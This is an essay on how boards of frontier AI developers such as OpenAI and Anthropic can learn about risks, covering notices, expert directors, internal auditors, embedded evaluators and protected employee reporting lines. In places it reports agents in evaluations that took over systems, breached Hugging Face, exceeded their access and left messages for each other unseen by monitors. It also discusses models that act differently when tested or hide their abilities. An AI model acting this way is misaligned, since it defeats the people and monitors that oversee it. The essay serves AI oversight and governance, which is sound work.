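Fontenot, Broder and colleagues (2026), in *Corporate Governance 2026*, write that directors are not normally liable for a company's violations unless they were directly involved or completely neglected supervision. So a director who reads a notice, asks questions and records the answers faces little risk of liability. Ignoring a notice is riskier for a director than never receiving one, and part of the purpose of sending notices is to create that pressure to act. Requiring specific facts in each notice would also make vague language easier to challenge.

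Executives have a reason to avoid putting warnings in writing, since a notice may expose their own mistakes. A voluntary rule is weakest here because the executives it would embarrass decide whether to follow it. A legal duty makes it riskier for them to leave out a warning than to include it.

A more practical problem is that notices to the board could leak. A detailed notice about the July 5 takeover would have described a flaw in Artifactory, software made by another company, JFrog. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6, but criminals who learned the details might have attacked other Artifactory users before those users could fix it. Directors need to know that agents took over a system and what the agents could reach from it, but they don't need to know the commands the agents used. SB 53 similarly limits access to reports made to the state. Its incident reports are exempt from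 California's public records law, and only officials who need them may see the reports on internal use.

A reporting duty cannot bring a board facts that nobody has detected. OpenAI later found that agents had written their first unauthorised file to the service on April 20, more than a month before any team is known to have noticed their activity. OpenAI estimates that its current software for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, if it had been running.

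A reporting duty might lead directors to assume wrongly that no notices means no incidents. Managers should therefore also send the committee a regular list of the tests and agents that the company does not monitor. In June 2026, OpenAI's list would have included its cyber evaluations.

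## Would expert directors and dedicated staff make boards better informed?

Directors can misunderstand even a complete and accurate test report. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) now has two members who could explain such a report to the others. Anthropic's equivalent committee has nobody from AI research. But studies of banks suggest that expert directors alone do not make a company safer, and that senior risk staff may matter more.

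### The experts on OpenAI's committee

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), directs the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI appointed him in 2024 for his work on AI safety and on robustness, meaning how well a system holds up when someone tries to make it fail. His research includes automated methods for evaluating robustness, so he should know how a weak safeguard can still score well on a test.

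Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and contributed to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of the models' answers. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and evaluated frontier models for the US government.

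The committee's other members have included Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency and can judge whether a model's weights are secure. Adam D'Angelo runs a technology company, and Nicole Seligman is a lawyer. They could follow a discussion of test results but would probably rely on Kolter and Christiano to notice flaws in the tests.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano explained why he had joined. He believes there is a meaningful risk that people will soon lose control of AI, catastrophically and irreversibly. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, but stressed that these numbers express his beliefs and do not come from a precise model.

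He gave two main reasons for his concern:

- **Speed:** AI may soon do all the work of AI research. Better models would then produce still better models, and six months could bring more progress in algorithms than nearly a decade of human research.
- **Training:** developers train agents to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to seek power, undermine human control and cover their tracks.

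Christiano does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on course to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believes OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if the company "rises to the occasion", and he wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices.

Both of his concerns are about what happens inside a developer, often before a model is released. The SSC's known sources of information are weakest there, so Christiano may be most useful by asking about internal models. If someone had told him that agents in separate tests were leaving messages for one another, he would have seen at once why it mattered.

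He can ask questions at the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer, but his power to stop a release comes from his vote on the SSC. The 2025 memorandum guarantees the committee's chair an observer's place but does not appear to guarantee one to other members, so Christiano's access to the meetings may be easier to withdraw than Kolter's.

Christiano also remains a senior technical adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself there from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This limits the conflict of interest, but he will no longer see how the government's tests of other companies' models compare with OpenAI's.

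### Anthropic's directors and trustees

Dario Amodei is the only Anthropic director with a background in AI research, and he is the chief executive whom the others oversee. The safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, therefore has no member with that background. Narasimhan is a doctor who runs a drug company, and his industry has long experience of staged trials and of side effects that appear only after a drug goes on sale. He may be good at asking what a test could have missed, but he would need help to judge the answer.

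The trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) come from a wider range of fields. In October 2026, Kahn listed four trustees and one vacancy.

| Trustee | Background | Most useful knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Managing a large organisation with a public mission |
| Richard Fontaine | Runs the Center for a New American Security; worked at the State Department and National Security Council | Military customers and foreign spies |
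| Ben Bernanke | Chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014 | Risks that build up unnoticed across many institutions |
| Chris Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist; advises the government on defence as a member of the JASON group | Measurement, error and weak evidence |

Stubbs is the best equipped of the four to read an evaluation. He helped show that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which required astronomers to rule out other explanations for faint signals. He has also written about whether scientists can reproduce research done with AI when a model gives different answers to the same question, a problem that also affects capability evaluations.

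Zvi Mowshowitz is therefore right that the trust has more expertise in governance than in AI safety. The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) called Bernanke a rare heavyweight for a structure that critics still question. His reputation may make executives take the trust more seriously, but it will not help him interpret a test of whether a model is hiding its abilities.

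Anthropic can reply that the trust's main job is to choose directors, which requires good judgement of people. This is a reasonable but incomplete defence of three of the appointments, because the trustees must also approve any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' models. They can hardly do that well without understanding the comparisons. Christiano himself was one of the trust's first trustees, and appointing another alignment researcher to the vacancy would be an easy improvement.

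### What happened at banks

During the financial crisis of 2007–2008, Bernanke observed that senior managers at some firms had not realised how much they stood to lose on risky mortgages. They knew about the mortgages on their own books but had overlooked their exposure through other companies and complex securities.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, quote this remark and test whether better risk management helped. They studied 72 American banking groups, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index from six facts about each bank:

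- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that officer was an executive
- whether the officer was among its five best-paid executives
- how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and lower "tail risk" during the crisis. Tail risk is the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. An increase of one standard deviation in the index, a fairly typical difference between banks, was associated with about 11% less tail risk.

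Cautious banks might take fewer risks anyway and also hire stronger risk officers. Ellul and Yerramilli partly addressed this by following the same banks from 1995 to 2010. A bank tended to have lower tail risk in the year after its risk-management score rose, which a fixed difference in culture between banks cannot explain. They still advise caution about the size of the effect during the financial crisis.

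Four of the six facts concern the rank and pay of one employee. Every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer by 2008, but in 2009 that officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5% of them. An AI developer's directors could check the same facts about its head of safety. Anthropic does well on one of them, because its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve Risk Reports alongside the chief executive.

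The comparison with AI is limited because share prices reflect losses to shareholders, while a dangerous model might mainly hurt other people. Banks can also learn from long records of bad loans, but AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes. The study supports giving risk staff high standing, but it cannot show how much safer this would make an AI company.

The evidence on expert directors is less encouraging. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis and performed worse during it.

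An earlier draft, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers 193 to 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with assets above $1 billion. The proportion of financial experts among independent directors rose from 22% to 27%. Share prices fell by an average of 40% during the crisis, and an increase of one standard deviation in the proportion of experts was associated with a further 5% fall. This link disappeared across the whole sample once the draft controlled for property loans and similar exposures, but it persisted among larger banks.

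In a summary of their research, Minton and colleagues (2011) offered two explanations. Experts who act for shareholders may favour risk because shareholders keep the gains while others bear part of the losses. Experts may also be more willing to approve complex products because they are familiar with them. The researchers found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked experts to approve their plans. But banks that wanted more risk may have chosen more experts, and the researchers acknowledge in the draft that such banks might have done even worse without them.

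Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members’ Professional Background on Banks’ Risk-Taking*, found a similar pattern at 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. Banks whose boards had more financial expertise took more risk and performed no better. Cooperatives belong to their members and have no stock market investors, so pressure from such investors is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The study suggests overconfidence among entrepreneurs on the boards.

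The shareholder explanation applies less to the SSC, whose members serve a nonprofit, than to the boards of Alphabet and Meta. Familiarity could affect any of them, because a director who has worked with AI agents for years may stop being alarmed by behaviour that would shock a newcomer, though Christiano's estimates don't suggest that he is complacent.

Minton and colleagues also defined experts broadly, counting accountants, business professors and professional investors, most of whom had never managed a bank's risks. An equivalent definition in AI would include anyone who had sold an AI product or invested in a start-up. Kolter and Christiano have a narrower expertise, in how AI systems fail, and the study did not test the equivalent in banking.

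Research on bank risk committees suggests that this narrower expertise helps. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required large American banks to have a board risk committee. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks forced to create one did not become less risky. Banks that had set one up voluntarily had lower risk, especially when its members had more expertise in risk.

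Fan and Nguyen propose requiring a safety committee at every AI start-up, but a company that does not want one may appoint a weak committee to comply with the law. In interviews, Stulz and colleagues found that tasks required by regulators left committees less time for monitoring. A law that required an AI safety committee to complete many forms could therefore make it less well informed.

### Why an independent board may hear less

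Adding tougher, more independent directors can also make a chief executive more secretive. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; final version 2007) models this mathematically. In the model, the board advises the chief executive and monitors them, which means overruling them when it prefers a different project. The chief executive likes getting advice but doesn't want to lose control.

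1. Shareholders choose how independent the board is. A more independent board finds it easier to monitor.
2. The chief executive learns something important about the company's options. With probability *c*, the board does not know it, and the chief executive decides whether to share it.
3. The board gathers some information of its own and decides how closely to monitor. This determines *π*, the probability that it takes control of the decision.
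4. If the board takes control, it picks the project. Otherwise the chief executive picks it, after hearing the board's advice.

When the chief executive shares information, the board gives better advice but can also better see when to intervene, so *π* rises. An independent board can increase its monitoring more easily, which makes honesty riskier for the chief executive.

An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the decision. Suppose keeping control is worth 10 points to the chief executive. The board's advice adds 3 points if the directors have the information and 1 point if they do not. If the board takes control, the chief executive gets nothing.

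| | Friendly board | Independent board |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing control after staying silent | 20% | 40% |
| Chance of losing control after sharing | 30% | 70% |
| Expected points from staying silent | 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 | 0.6 × 11 = 6.6 |
| Expected points from sharing | 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 | 0.3 × 13 = 3.9 |
| Best choice for the chief executive | Share | Stay silent |

The independent board has more power here but less knowledge. It cannot simply punish executives for not reporting information, because directors may not know what information exists. They would have trouble telling a chief executive who hid a failed test from one who never heard about it.

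Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may do better with a friendlier board, but this does not follow for a board with a public mission. The SSC exists to stop releases that are dangerous to outsiders, so a friendly committee that knew about every danger and stopped nothing would be useless. Their conclusion also comes from a theoretical model, with no data on real boards. The theory could explain Altman's reticence with OpenAI's directors in 2023, but ordinary carelessness could explain it too.

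One of the model's two suggested remedies is to have separate boards for advice and monitoring, as some European countries do, so that a chief executive can seek advice without giving information to the people who might overrule them. OpenAI has two boards, but Kolter and Christiano observe the Group's meetings, so Altman cannot ask the Group's board for advice without the SSC's experts hearing about it. Removing the observers would separate the boards more fully, but the SSC would lose one of its few guaranteed sources of information.

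A better remedy for OpenAI is to reduce *c*, the chance that only the chief executive knows something important. If the board can learn about a failed test from someone else, the chief executive gains less by hiding it. This is one of the main arguments for giving the committee its own staff.

### Staff, money and models

Expert directors still have little time. Kolter runs a university department, Christiano has a government job, and the SSC has no known staff to help them.

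A team of eight could read the full evaluations, follow up unanswered questions and prepare a one-page list of doubts before each meeting. It would need researchers who can run capability evaluations, a security engineer who understands access logs, and someone employees trust enough to talk to. In June 2026, such a team might have connected the message board with the suspicious activity, because it would have been talking to both groups of employees who had seen signs of trouble.

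The team could use the Foundation's existing right to the Group's models to repeat doubtful tests. In the discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter asked whether the board could employ safety researchers who did not work for the business. The published commitments do not seem to prevent the board from doing so.

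The committee would do better to hire its own staff than to borrow them from the Group. It should decide whom to hire and dismiss, and the staff's pay should not depend on the Group's share price. The staff would also need a fixed budget that managers could not cut in response to awkward questions.

At $1 million each per year, including computing and secure offices, the eight would cost $8 million a year. OpenAI valued the Foundation's stake in the Group at about $130 billion at the restructuring, so the annual cost would be less than 0.01% of the stake. Anthropic's trust has no comparable wealth, and the company would probably have to pay for its staff. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance mentions an administrative trustee, a Delaware institution with narrow administrative powers, but it can't replace people who can read an evaluation. Anthropic could make the trust less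 dependent on the company by committing the money several years in advance.

The less visible drawbacks may be larger. Eight more people would have access to dangerous models, and researchers would spend time answering their questions. Managers might also become more guarded around the team, as Adams and Ferreira's model predicts, so it would need access to records and employees without the chief executive's permission. It is somewhat encouraging that Stulz and colleagues found in interviews that banks' risk committees monitored managers instead of just approving their proposals.

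Directors might also treat their own expertise as a substitute for staff. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks whose independent directors had more experience in finance tended to have weaker risk management functions. OpenAI's board could make the same mistake if it concluded that Kolter and Christiano's expertise made dedicated staff unnecessary.

### Experts from a small field

Few people can judge whether an AI model is hiding its abilities, and many of them have worked for the companies they would oversee. Christiano helped develop training methods that OpenAI still relies on. He has since criticised how developers train agents, but he may still share assumptions with the researchers whose work he reviews.

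Some commenters on LessWrong worried about Christiano's independence. One, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that such ties had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity, and that AI companies had captured much of the field. Another pointed out that Christiano had never said publicly whether he signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and said he owns no OpenAI shares. A commenter who shared this concern found his explanation reasonable.

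His silence about the agreement is a fair concern, because the public depends on directors like him to speak up if the SSC fails. But when he joined, he said publicly that OpenAI was not on course to make the risk acceptable, which few new directors would say about their own company. Excluding everyone who has worked at a frontier developer would also leave very few candidates who understand how these companies train and test their models.

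Anthropic's trust has a related problem. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge, joined it in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), and left in August to become the company's chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. But trustees who hope to work for Anthropic may hesitate to annoy its executives, even though trustees own no shares. Requiring trustees to wait two years before taking a job there would reduce the temptation.

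Boards can also recruit some of their experts from other fields. An air accident investigator may know little about alignment, but would be used to asking why two teams that saw the same fault didn't tell each other. Such an investigator has no career in AI to protect, and could work alongside specialists who can judge whether the answers make sense.

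## How can a board check what management tells it?

Expert directors can spot a weakness in a test report only if managers send them the report. To find out what managers have missed or left out, a board needs sources the chief executive does not control. It could use internal auditors who report to the directors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, or employees who can safely contact a director. OpenAI and Anthropic have both begun to let in outside evaluators, and one of OpenAI's evaluators will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). But OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may have made its employees more reluctant to speak up.

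### What internal auditors would do

Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work, and report to its board as well as its managers. They are standard at listed companies, banks and public bodies. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, was among the first to argue that frontier AI developers could use internal auditors to check risks that tests of a single model miss. In 2024 he identified three difficulties: audits could slow releases, few auditors understand AI, and auditors would struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders.

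*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into practical choices. A chief audit executive would run the unit and report directly to the board. This person would rank the company's risks and propose a list of audits, usually for the next 12 months. The directors would approve the list, so managers could not keep an embarrassing subject off it by themselves.

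The auditors would work at three levels.

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly findings go out of date | Suitable frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether capability evaluations show what a model can really do, and whether its safeguards withstand attack | Quickly, as people find new ways around safeguards | Every three to six months for the greatest risks |
| System | Security of the weights, access to unreleased models, monitoring and incident response | More slowly | Yearly for stable controls; continuous automated checks for others |
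| Governance | Who decides on releases, whether warnings reach the board, and whether the company keeps its safety promises | Slowly | Yearly |

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are expensive and can delay a release. Governance audits cost less because they rely on interviews and documents, but they can make a company look safer than it is. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, a credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. It had documented procedures for handling incidents but had not fixed a weakness it knew about.

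System audits would add the most to what AI companies' boards already receive, because developers often hire outsiders to test their models but rarely to check who can use them. A system audit at OpenAI in spring 2026 could have found that the software for monitoring models' reasoning was not running on the company's cyber evaluations, even if the auditors did not know about the agents' message board.

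### Who audits, how often and with what access

A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Its own staff know the systems and can work without sharing secrets outside the company, but outsiders may accuse the company of judging its own work. An outside firm can start sooner and looks more independent, but it has to learn how the company works and may be lenient with a client that also buys its consulting services.

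Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent chief auditor inside the company brings in specialists when needed. The chief auditor could keep the most sensitive evidence away from the specialists. A company can also change its approach over time. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all its internal audits in 2018 and had brought most in-house by 2024.

Annual audits are normal in other industries but may be too slow for AI. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing cyberattacks that used its model. By November, it had disclosed a campaign in which AI did at least 80% of the work. An audit plan written that summer could have been out of date by autumn. Professional guidance recommends reviewing audit plans at least quarterly, and auditors can complete an urgent, narrower review in six to eight weeks.

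More frequent audits also require staff to spend more time answering auditors' questions, which leaves a safety team less time to make models safe. Automated checks reduce this burden, but someone has to verify that the software works correctly.

Auditors need four kinds of information:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, policies and board minutes
- **Procedural:** instructions and system designs that show how the policies should work
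- **Operational:** interviews and incident records that show what people actually do
- **Technical:** logs, test results, code and, in some cases, model weights

An auditor with only the first two kinds of access can confirm that a company has a sensible rule but not that anyone follows it. Technical access is the most dangerous to grant, because a careless or dishonest auditor could leak a model's weights. A company can reduce this risk by having auditors work in a sealed environment for a limited time and recording everything they open. If it still refuses access, the auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance.

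### Does any developer have such a unit?

It is unclear whether any frontier AI developer has internal auditors who cover catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' internal controls as a whole. Alphabet, Meta and now Anthropic are listed companies, so they probably have ordinary internal auditors, but auditors who check accounts and legal compliance may never look at a capability evaluation.

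If OpenAI's chief auditor reported only to the Group's directors, the Foundation's SSC would still depend on the company it oversees for information. The auditor should therefore also send the SSC every report on model safety. At Anthropic, these reports should go to the safety and risk committee.

As with a committee's own staff, the directors should control the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal.

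### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Some models also detect when someone is testing them and may then behave better than usual. Outsiders can deal with these problems only if they see how a company trains, monitors and uses its models.

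In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised such evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" at Anthropic, and Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. On November 16 OpenAI announced its first agreements, with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
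| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; unpaid |

Unlike customers, the assessors will see unreleased models, training records and the results of OpenAI's own tests. They can also speak to some of its researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's work looked more like a contract to help OpenAI than an independent check.

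NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

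The restriction on conversations matters to a board because an assessor who could talk freely to different teams might connect separate warnings, like those before the Hugging Face attack. Employees may also keep quiet if they have to ask permission before talking to the assessor.

### What the assessors can publish and tell the SSC

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers would know that something was missing but not what it was.

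Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has the clearest way to report to the directors. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the SSC will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The public report cannot include results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee's version can. The committee has few other known sources of information about such models.

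Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disagreements go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI and then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). If that does not resolve them, Transluce can approach the SSC directly. The committee would then learn which records OpenAI's managers did not want an outsider to see.

OpenAI also has general rules on oversight and disputes for all four assessors, so the others may have a similar route to the committee. They should have one, because a report written for OpenAI's researchers could help them without the directors ever seeing it.

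In September, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. It is reasonable to fix a weakness before making it public, but the SSC should hear about problems when managers do, while it can still influence the repair.

Transluce will see only a handful of models and selected tests, and it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI also had to approve Transluce's staff. The pilot should end in mid-January 2027. The two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment afterwards but have not settled the details, and OpenAI could decline to continue if it disliked the findings.

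### What METR learned about Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much an outside reviewer can add to a company's own account. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk.

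Directors could easily miss that distinction. A report's conclusion that "the risk is low" is equally reassuring whether the safeguards are good or the model is too weak to do much harm. If it depends on the model being weak, directors can no longer rely on it once there is a stronger model.

METR read Anthropic's internal report, including examples that the company had withheld from the public version. These examples led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review or removed parts of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote the review, made only minor changes after hearing from the company, and none to their conclusions.

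Anthropic's directors probably saw the withheld examples before METR's review came out, because the company's policy entitles them to the Risk Report. It is unclear whether they reached METR's conclusion about monitoring themselves or needed METR to point out what the examples meant.

METR's reviewers had only the internal report to work from, so they could not check whether it left something out. Anthropic has since given METR more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company computers, a place to work and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

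On November 5, METR published two reports based on this deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. A director who read the review and the announcement would have had good reason to ask whether the company had been months late in recognizing this.

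The second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers move faster.

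That is a legitimate reason to withhold evidence from the public, but not from Anthropic's own directors. It is unclear whether they received the unredacted assessment. They should have received it. METR wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so directors who saw only the conclusions could not tell which interpretation managers preferred.

METR has also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found gaps.

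### How independent are the evaluators?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

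Friendships could make an evaluator less willing to write something damaging. But METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim in its February 2026 report that the risk was very low.

METR's lack of authority matters less if a board uses it for information, because the directors can already stop a release. Revocable access is a more serious weakness. If managers can end an assessment, the evaluator has a reason to be tactful, and the board could lose its source just when relations with management turn bad. Boards could fix this by signing the contracts themselves, setting a minimum term and requiring their consent to end an assessment early.

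### The three dismissed researchers

Outside evaluators depend on a developer's employees to explain what they are looking at. One of METR's main contacts at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher who had worked with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired him and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

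OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR.

The following week the researchers sent a letter to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body, the Mission Advisory Council. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, each of them answers a different concern:

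- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on working with outsiders, which the company was still developing during the investigation.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He had discussed this work with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it.
- Wang still had access to an executive's e-mail, which she had received for recruiting, because the IT department had not removed it when she asked. She accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes.

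They also mentioned rumours that they had shared a "board-level memo". They wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they never had a chance to respond, and that they believed the allegation was mistaken. They denied leaking information to the press.

The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors and to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor. It also asks for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. These requests are sensible regardless of what the three did.

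Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals. The researchers have an interest in defending themselves, and OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it in a way that frightened their colleagues. In its reply, OpenAI addressed its reasons for firing them but not the effect on those colleagues, who saw three people lose their jobs after working closely with evaluators and, in Balesni's case, directors.

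The SSC is better placed to find out. It could ask for the investigation file, interview the three and check whether anyone counted their contacts with directors against them. It is not publicly known whether the SSC has done so or answered the letter.

### A protected line to directors

OpenAI's normal route for safety concerns is through management. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (January 12, 2026), employees should first raise concerns in ordinary discussions. If that fails, they can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". It may also conclude that the right people are already dealing with it.

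OpenAI's whistleblowing policy forbids retaliation, protects anonymity and lets employees go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. When AIWI, a group that presses AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, compared them, it called OpenAI's the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier AI company. At the time, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published none.

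But the policy lists no way for an employee to write directly to a director. The Compliance team decides whether the SSC hears about a concern, and the experts it consults may include the people who made the decision in dispute. OpenAI began introducing a new reporting process in September, which may improve this. Under SB 53's quarterly rule, directors would receive some anonymous warnings, but up to three months late.

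A better line would send messages to someone who works for the committee rather than for management. That person could sort them by urgency but not discard any, and at least one independent director should be able to read them all. The employee should get confirmation within a few days that a director has seen the message.

Employees also need written permission to send evidence to directors. Without it, a researcher may worry that describing an unreleased model's behaviour or attaching a test result would break a confidentiality rule. The company could state that showing safety information to its own directors through the secure line is never a breach. This permission would not cover sending the same file to a journalist.

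Retaliation is harder to prevent, because a manager can usually find another reason to dismiss someone. The SSC could review every proposed dismissal of a safety or security employee before it takes effect. Reviewing all of them would keep managers from learning which employees had used the line. The company could still suspend someone's access immediately if it suspected theft.

The review would delay some justified dismissals, and it would not guarantee anonymity. If only four people know about a failed test, their manager can guess who reported it. Directors can make guessing harder by asking several teams for records at once, so that the request doesn't point to one person.

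Employees can also be mistaken or have a grudge. OpenAI's directors relied on a memo full of second-hand claims when they dismissed Altman in 2023. A board that receives a message from an employee should therefore open an inquiry and have someone other than the sender check the facts before reaching a conclusion.

### How the three sources compare

| | Internal auditors | Outside evaluators | Employees |
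|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong if directors control the chief auditor's job and pay | Moderate, because managers usually control access | Weak unless directors protect their jobs |
| Speed | Six to eight weeks for an urgent review; longer for a full audit | Weeks or months | The same day |
| Technical depth | Good on controls; needs specialists for models | High, but within a limited scope | Very high on their own work, less elsewhere |
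| Risk of leaks | Low | Higher, as more outsiders see secrets | Low through a secure line |
| Nobody has detected the problem | Can find tests and agents that nobody monitors | Can find behaviour the company's tests missed | Little help |
| Somebody detected it but did not pass it up | Can find it in incident records, but late | Can find it only within the agreed scope | Best source |
| Somebody misreported it | Can compare the report with the records | Can repeat a test or check the reasoning | Can correct it, if they see the report |
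| Directors did not understand it | Can explain failures of controls | Can explain what test results mean | Can explain their own findings |

Employees are the fastest and cheapest source of information. A board could open a secure line for employee reports within weeks, while an audit unit might take a year to hire staff and learn the systems. But through the line, the board would learn only what employees have noticed and are willing to report.

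Outside evaluators are better than internal auditors at finding what the company has overlooked, and they can tell directors when a reassuring result rests on weak evidence. But they are a poor substitute for a permanent unit. Six people on a four-month visit will not know whether managers have made the promised repairs a year later, which internal auditors routinely check.

The sources are most useful together. An employee might warn a director that nobody monitors a group of agents. Internal auditors could confirm this from the logs within weeks, and an outside evaluator could then examine what the agents had been doing. Each source would also make it riskier for managers to mislead the board, since they could not be sure what the directors already knew.
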